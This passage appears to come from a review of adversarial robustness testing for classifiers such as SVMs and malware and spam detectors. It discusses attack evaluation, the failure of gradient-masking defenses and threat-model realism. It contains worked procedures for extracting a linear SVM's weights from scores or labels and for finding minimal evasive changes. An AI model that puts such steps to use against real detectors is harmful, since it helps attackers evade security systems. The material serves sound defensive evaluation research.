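Islam and Shihavuddin repeated their main checks on data from a laboratory gas pipeline and on two simulated power grids. They set most of the success thresholds beforehand. The table shows four of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Main data | Gas pipeline | Smaller grid | Larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-kernel SVM: retention under transfer minus white-box | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
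| RBF SVM: white-box retention at 0.5σ minus at the worst budget | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Labels changed by noise: quantum-kernel SVM relative to RBF SVM | 1.86 times | 0.97 times | – | – |
| White-box retention: quantum-kernel SVM minus RBF SVM | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Only the first effect clearly reappeared on the gas data, and its size depends on the budget. The transfer attack did more damage at 0.2σ than at 0.5σ, and using the 0.2σ result shrinks the gap from 0.56 to 0.36. The quantum-kernel SVM's unusual sensitivity to noise did not reappear. Neither did the effect of a badly fitted surrogate, because the gas surrogate fitted its data well.

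On the simulated grids, the transfer and white-box attacks did nearly the same damage, probably because of the budget. Random noise of 0.5σ was enough to make the quantum-kernel SVM and every nonlinear classical detector give the same answer for nearly all rows, so a better attack could do little more damage. The gap had also closed on handwritten digits once the budget was large enough for every attack to succeed.

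The attacks on the main data also assume that the attacker has extensive control. At 0.5σ, they noticeably change 108 or 109 of the 128 original measurements, without keeping them consistent with the physics of the grid. On the simulated grids, an operator's standard test for bad data flagged every row altered in this way. Attacks that were consistent with the physics passed the test about as often as normal data, and at 0.1σ they still cut the quantum-kernel SVM's score from about 0.99 to 0.26 and 0.25.

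### A classifier with no slope to follow

A second 2026 study, *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues), found that transfer attacks can badly understate a classifier's weakness. Fuzzy ARTMAP learns from a single pass through its data. It stores many categories, each tied to one class, and gives an input the class of the best-matching category. Because only that category counts, the output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so plain gradient descent has no slope to follow.

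Their white-box attack uses the strength of every match instead of only the winner. If category j matches the input with strength Tⱼ, the attack gives class c the probability

p(c) = Σ exp(Tⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(Tₖ/τ)

where the upper sum covers only the categories of class c and the lower sum covers all of them. The attack then lowers the probability of the true class by gradient descent. The constant τ sets how strongly the best match dominates. This smooth formula only guides the search, and the unmodified classifier decides whether the attack has succeeded.

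The table gives success rates on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 of the full brightness range. The improved surrogate is a neural network with a penalty on large gradients.

| Attack | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 89% | 100% | 96% |
| Transfer, ordinary surrogate | 97% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Transfer, improved surrogate | 98% | 19% | 84% | 26% |
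| Square, 5,000 queries | 64% | 28% | 61% | 80% |

On the letters, a tester who used only the ordinary transfer attack would report that 88% of images survive, but only 4% survive the white-box attack. Square comes much closer to the white-box result on the letters, but it is the weakest of the four attacks on USPS. Even a tester who ran all three black-box attacks and kept the best result would report a survival rate 2 points higher than under the white-box attack on USPS and 61 points higher on MNIST.

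The white-box attack's success rate depends on its settings. On USPS with a budget of 0.20, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time with τ = 0.01 but only 54.1% with τ = 0.10. The same model, facing an attacker with the same knowledge, would therefore have had a white-box accuracy of 6% or 46%, depending on τ.

The choice of attack also determined whether a defense appeared to help or hurt. Cairns and colleagues trained the classifier on altered images that they had made once, against an earlier version of the model. Averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, this training raised accuracy on USPS from 48.4% to 63.8% under transfer attacks but lowered it from 21.7% to 12.6% under white-box attacks. The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST. According to Cairns and colleagues, further training moved the boundary, so the altered images no longer matched the final model's weaknesses. They conclude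 that testers should always attack the final version.

An attacker can follow the gradient of a two-class SVM's score, so they don't need a workaround for flat outputs. They do need one for a one-versus-one SVM if they use only its votes, which stay constant until one of them flips. If they know the model, they can instead follow the gradients of the pairwise scores that determine the votes.

### How neural-network defenses failed

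The same problem had occurred on a larger scale in research on neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defenses against white-box attacks, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defenses appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

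They distinguish three ways such defenses spoil the gradient, and each needs a different remedy. The table gives one example of each, with its accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

| Problem | Defense | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong gradients | Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random gradients | Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
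| Vanishing or exploding gradients | PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding, so the defense had made the network less robust.

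In the original evaluation, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%. This was already a warning sign, and it is the same kind of reversal as on Han and Rubinstein's SVMs.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the randomized defense by averaging the gradient over many random choices, since a change to the input that fools the classifier under one resizing may fail under the next. The defense's designers had dismissed an attack over a large set of random choices as computationally impossible.

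Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that the designers of two of the nine defenses had reported. Both defenses trained the network on altered images.

### Adaptive attacks

From these cases, Athalye and colleagues conclude that every evaluation of a defense needs an adaptive attack. They define this as an attack designed after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the agreed threat model. If the designers change the defense in response, they need a new attack. A standard attack with full access to the parameters doesn't meet this definition, because it may not use what makes the model unusual.

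By this standard, plain gradient descent on a narrow-kernel SVM is a white-box attack but hardly an adaptive one. Han and Rubinstein's quotient attack comes closer, since they designed it around how descent had failed. Using a smoother surrogate against a narrow kernel, or a step size suited to the kernel's width, would also count as adaptive.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a gradient attack is failing:

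- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Some inputs survive even when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

The last sign appeared clearly in the power-grid benchmark, where the RBF SVM's score rose with the budget. A label-only form of the fourth sign appeared when noise produced errors at smaller distances than HopSkipJump had found. Neither SVM had a defense that could have interfered with the attacks, so an ordinary kernel and common default settings were enough to produce these signs.

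### Checklists and current practice

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist of common evaluation errors. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", and they expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass every item. Some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy them all. They warn that following the list without thinking about the particular defense is likely to do harm.

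One defense paper's answers to the checklist show the difficulty. A version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) that postdates the checklist goes through it item by item. It describes a reasonable range of attacks, including transfer, random search and one designed for the model. But under the threat model heading, it simply states that the defense doesn't use masked gradients, which an evaluation has to determine. Several other answers only refer to the same figure.

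Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five warning signs as proof that a defense was sound. They studied defenses that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the signs don't cover every way of spoiling gradients, which Athalye and colleagues had said from the start might be the case. So although any one of the signs is good evidence that an attack was bad, the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that it was good.

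Studies from 2026 suggest that practice has improved unevenly. Cairns and colleagues designed an attack for their classifier, compared it with three black-box attacks and reported that it passed four checks adapted from the 2018 list. They left out random sampling and the test with an unlimited budget. Leaving out the unlimited-budget test matters on MNIST, where 11% of images survived the largest budget they tried. Yadav and colleagues also checked their kernel machines for masking, but their method can stall in the same places as gradient descent.

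Islam and Shihavuddin went further and measured how much each evaluation choice changed their results. When they reproduced every attack from its random seed, they found that HopSkipJump's starting point was uncontrolled. When they checked that every model had been trained as intended, they found the badly fitted neural network. Their comparison is still incomplete because they ran no white-box attack on the three tree-based detectors, although one designed for trees has existed since 2016. The scores for those detectors are therefore only upper bounds. On one of them, Square reduced the score to 0.088, compared with 0.340 under transfer.

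Standard attacks also still miss errors in ordinary neural networks. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe projected gradient descent and its variants as almost a universal benchmark, then show how they can fail. On one image, projected gradient descent cut the probability of the correct class to 30%, but the next most likely class reached only 20%, so the predicted label stayed correct. Another attack left the correct class at 35% but raised a wrong one to 57%, which changed the label. Their method therefore lowers the probability of the correct class first, then concentrates the remaining probability on a single wrong class.

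This failure can occur in an SVM that computes one score per class, but not when there are only two classes, because lowering one probability then raises the other by the same amount. Han and Rubinstein built their quotient attack in 2017 to deal with the same problem.

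## Does keeping the model secret protect it?

A black-box test measures what an attacker can do without the trained parameters, so its result holds only while attackers lack them. Attackers can get the parameters by stealing the model file or by reconstructing the model from its answers, which is called model extraction. A linear SVM that returns exact scores has almost no protection against extraction.

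### Recovering a linear SVM from its scores

Suppose the target has the weights w = (3, 4) and the constant b = −5 from the earlier example. An attacker who knows only that it is a linear SVM with two features can send three queries:

| Query | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | b = −5 |
| (1, 0) | −2 | first weight = −2 − (−5) = 3 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | second weight = −1 − (−5) = 4 |

After three queries, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate, as before, that the malicious input (3, 1) needs an ℓ2 change of just over 1.6, so there is no longer a gap between the white-box and black-box evaluations.

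The attacker must find d weights, one for each feature, and one constant. Each exact score gives one linear equation, so the attacker needs d + 1 queries. Almost any d + 1 random inputs will work, and the attacker can send them all at once.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regression models by querying them. Logistic regression computes a linear score g(x), as a linear SVM does, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))). The attacker inverts that formula to recover the score for each query, then solves the resulting linear equations for the model's weights. On two-class datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copy agreed with the target on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, the attack would have cost less than ten cents.

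An SVM that returns probabilities is nearly as exposed. scikit-learn converts the SVM's scores to probabilities using a logistic curve with two fitted constants. An attacker who doesn't know these constants can invert the standard logistic curve instead and get a scaled and shifted copy of g. The recovered weights still point in the right direction, and the attacker can correct the constant term by searching for a point where the label changes.

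Rounding the scores gives only limited protection. If the SVM in the example rounded its scores to the nearest 100, the queries (0, 0), (1000, 0) and (0, 1000) would return 0, 3000 and 4000, which again gives weights of 3 and 4. This attack requires features that can take such large values, and it fails with rounded probabilities, which are all 0 or 1 far from the boundary. But when Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of multiclass logistic regressions to four or five decimal places, extraction worked as well as before. With two or three places, it was weaker but still far better than extraction from labels alone.

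### When the classifier returns only labels

Labels reveal where the boundary lies, and for a linear SVM that is enough. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave a method for any linear classifier. On the same example it works like this:

1. Take one input that the SVM labels malicious and one that it labels benign, here (3, 1) and (0, 0). Change the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the label changes. It changes at (0, 1), so the first feature has a positive weight.
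2. Run a binary search between (3, 1) and (0, 1). The boundary is at (1/3, 1).
3. Lower the first feature by 1, to −2/3, and search for the increase in the second feature that leads back to the boundary. It is 0.75, so the second weight is 1/0.75 = 4/3 times the first.
4. Repeat the search in line 3 for every other feature.

The result is w = (1, 4/3) and b = −5/3, the true values divided by 3. Labels don't determine the scale, but dividing all the parameters by 3 doesn't move the boundary.

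Each search returns an approximation, and greater precision takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most to run this attack effectively on their logistic regressions, 50 times as many as with exact probabilities. The counts should carry over to linear SVMs, because the labels a linear classifier returns depend only on its hyperplane. The researchers also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy on the labels, queries points near the copy's boundary and trains it again. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the target on more than 99% of inputs.

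Line 3 fails if features can only be present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. But a spammer can evade the filter without knowing which features can affect the label. The spammer starts from a legitimate email and lists its differences from the spam, then drops every difference that isn't needed to pass the filter and replaces two differences with one wherever the email still passes. If all changes count equally, the final email differs from the spam by at most twice the smallest number of changes needed to pass.

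Lowd and Meek tried the attack on two linear spam filters, neither of them an SVM, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. The attack failed to start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

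### Evading without extracting

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can find a nearly minimal change without reconstructing the boundary. The method works if the malicious or the benign region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear SVM are convex.

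Under an ℓ1 budget of C, the allowed inputs form a diamond around the original, and at each corner only one feature has changed. If the malicious region is convex and every corner is malicious, so is the whole diamond. The attacker therefore only has to query the corners:

- At C = 1, the corners around (3, 1) score 11, 5, 12 and 4. All are malicious, so evasion takes a change of more than 1.
- At C = 4, the corner (3, −3) scores −8 and evades the SVM.
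- At C = 2, between the two, the lowest corner score is exactly 0, which still counts as malicious.
- At C = 2.83 and then C = 2.38, a corner evades.

The attacker has now found a change of size 2.38 that evades the classifier, while the true minimum is just over 2. With 100 features, a starting range of 1 to 16 and a tolerance of 10%, this search takes five rounds of at most 200 queries each.

A refined version needs on the order of L + √L·d queries instead of L·d, where L is the number of rounds. Any method that guarantees success needs at least d queries and at least L. Under ℓ2, the search may need exponentially many queries when only the malicious region is convex. For a linear SVM, an ℓ2 attacker can avoid this by extracting the weights.

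### Extracting a kernel SVM

A polynomial kernel only increases the number of queries needed to extract the model. With two features, the kernel (x·xᵢ + 1)² expands into multiples of x₁², x₂², x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ plus a constant. The score is linear in these five quantities, so six exact scores are enough to recover it. With 100 features the number rises to 5,151, or to 176,851 for a cubic kernel. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the SVM returns only labels, the attacker can apply Lowd and Meek's method to the expanded features.

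The RBF kernel has infinitely many expanded features, so Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive retraining instead. They tried several values of γ and kept the one whose copy agreed best with the target. With the largest query budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, the copies were over 99% accurate.

If a copy gives the same labels as the original model on ordinary inputs, that alone is weak evidence that the copy is useful for evasion, because two linear SVMs can label those inputs almost equally well and still have very different weights. Tramèr and colleagues also compared labels on random inputs from the whole feature space, where a difference in weights would be obvious, but they didn't use their copies to build evasion attacks.

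Exact scores from an RBF SVM would also give the attacker equations, but these would be nonlinear, and the support vectors would be among the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues solved such a system for kernel logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM. The target model stored 20 training images of digits, which gave 1,490 unknowns, and the attack used 50,000 equations, ten per query. The solution contained recognizable copies of the training images, so extraction can expose private data as well as the decision boundary.

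An attacker with many inputs to disguise has a further reason to extract the model, because the extraction queries are made only once. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries this saves in a different attack, which reconstructs the faces of 40 people from a face-recognition model. Querying the model separately for each face would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took 41,216, and the researchers could then run the white-box attack on their own computer. An attacker with only a few files to disguise may prefer a direct search like EvadeHC.

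### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie militaire*. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Many people know a system's design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, whereas soldiers can change a key in minutes.

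The design of an SVM detector consists of its features and its learning algorithm, so the principle implies that a test should assume the attacker knows both. It is less clear whether the trained parameters can serve as the key. A good key is random, but an SVM's parameters are largely determined by its training data, and an attacker with similar data can train a useful surrogate. Using a key also shouldn't reveal it, yet each score a linear SVM returns gives the attacker a linear equation in its weights and bias.

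Replacing the parameters is also less reliable than replacing a key. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would still help after retraining, but left the question open. The cosines from Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment suggest that the answer depends on regularization. If a linear SVM were retrained on different images, an ℓ2 attack built on the old SVM would keep 88% of its strength with C = 0.01 but only 14% with C = 100. Retraining would therefore protect the weakly regularized SVM (C = 100) much more, but that SVM is also easier to evade for anyone who obtains the new parameters.

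Defenders still have reason to keep the parameters secret, because an attacker without them needs more time and queries. The analogy with cryptography is also limited. Good ciphers meet Kerckhoffs's standard, so cryptographers lose little by insisting on it. Malware detectors generally don't meet it, and a defender who insisted on it might reject measures that would stop most real attackers.

### The case that white-box tests overstate the risk

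The complaint that perfect knowledge is an unrealistic assumption goes back at least to Lowd and Meek, who made it about earlier work on spam. The best-known recent version is by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that have been known for decades.

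Attackers may also be unable to learn much from a deployed system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones are meant to block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. Its response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not find out what any one model decided. Even when queries are possible, attackers may rely on expertise instead of algorithms. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winners used 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes because they leave out people's time.

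Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. They gave these limits on queries:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
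| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Eight of 11 black-box attacks from the research literature needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few respondents chose. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Black-box tests can also overstate how well attacks work in practice. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries on image classifiers, but such attacks are less effective against real cloud services.

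The need to keep an input working restricts the attacker further. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks "not particularly practical" against network intrusion detectors, partly because the features of network traffic depend on each other. For example, a connection that carries 5,000 bytes in 10 packets must have an average packet size of 500. An attack that lowers only the average to 450 produces features that no real traffic could have. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors that keep learning are even harder to attack.

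The same problem affects other tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. Many tables represent a category, such as a network protocol, by several columns of which exactly one must be 1. A gradient step may turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), which represents no protocol. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that can repair such values and gives less weight to unrealistic attacks. Its distance penalty is only a partial remedy, because an impossible input still counts in full unless its total change from the original exceeds a threshold.

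### Replies to this case

Some of these objections concern the changes an attacker is allowed to make, not what the attacker knows. A white-box attack can obey every rule of the domain, as Pierazzi and colleagues showed when they evaded the Android malware detector DREBIN with working apps. If a test allows impossible network traffic, it should forbid that traffic, because hiding the model's parameters from the attacker won't rule it out.

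An attacker also doesn't need gradients to do similar damage. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by assuming that a real attacker would run much the same search but pick changes at random and keep the best. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which positions matter. The study didn't measure whether the random search does similar damage, but EvadeML and EvadeHC had already used random changes to evade Hidost on every file.

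The lack of known incidents is also weak evidence, because a malicious file contains no record of how its author chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research into detecting such attacks after the fact.

The survey covers only the access that companies knowingly grant, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be larger. Fewer than one in seven respondents worked in cybersecurity, so the averages may not describe malware detectors, which are designed to handle inputs from attackers. The query limits are less reassuring for a linear SVM than for a neural network, because 99 exact scores are enough to extract a linear SVM with 98 features. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, more than the 827 that adaptive retraining needed on average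 when only labels were available.

Nelson and colleagues give a different reason for making assumptions that favor the attacker. They assume the attacker can query any point in feature space. They admit that this won't be true everywhere, but their aim is to understand a classifier's vulnerabilities, not to design realistic attacks. That is a good reason to run a white-box test, but the result doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues' emphasis on cost is more useful for that prediction. They argue that a defense that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common.

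### What a black-box claim should state

"Robust to black-box attacks" is too vague to test, since papers differ on what a black-box attacker knows. A usable claim, with invented numbers, might read:

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector catches 80% of 1,000 malware files altered by an attacker who doesn't have its trained parameters. This attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, has 5,000 similar files, and can send 500 queries in total, each answered with a label. The attacker can add up to ten features but not remove any, and the malware must still work. If the attacker also has the trained parameters, detection falls to 35%.

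The query limit needs the most care. It should cover all the attacker's accounts and files together, because the attacker can combine the answers. If each account may send 100 queries a day, 21 accounts can send in one day the 2,050 queries that label-only extraction needed on average. The claim must also specify what each answer contains, since 500 labels reveal much less about a linear SVM than 500 exact scores. Suya and colleagues recommend accounting for the attacker's computing time too. Doing so can reveal that some attacks succeed notably more often than reported.

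The budget and the permitted changes should be the same for the 80% and 35% figures and should match what an attacker can do to a real file.

A defender who plans to retrain after a leak should also test that plan, by training a replacement on fresh data and running the attacks built on the leaked model against it. If most of those attacks still work, the defender will need to change something besides the parameters, such as the features or the regularization.
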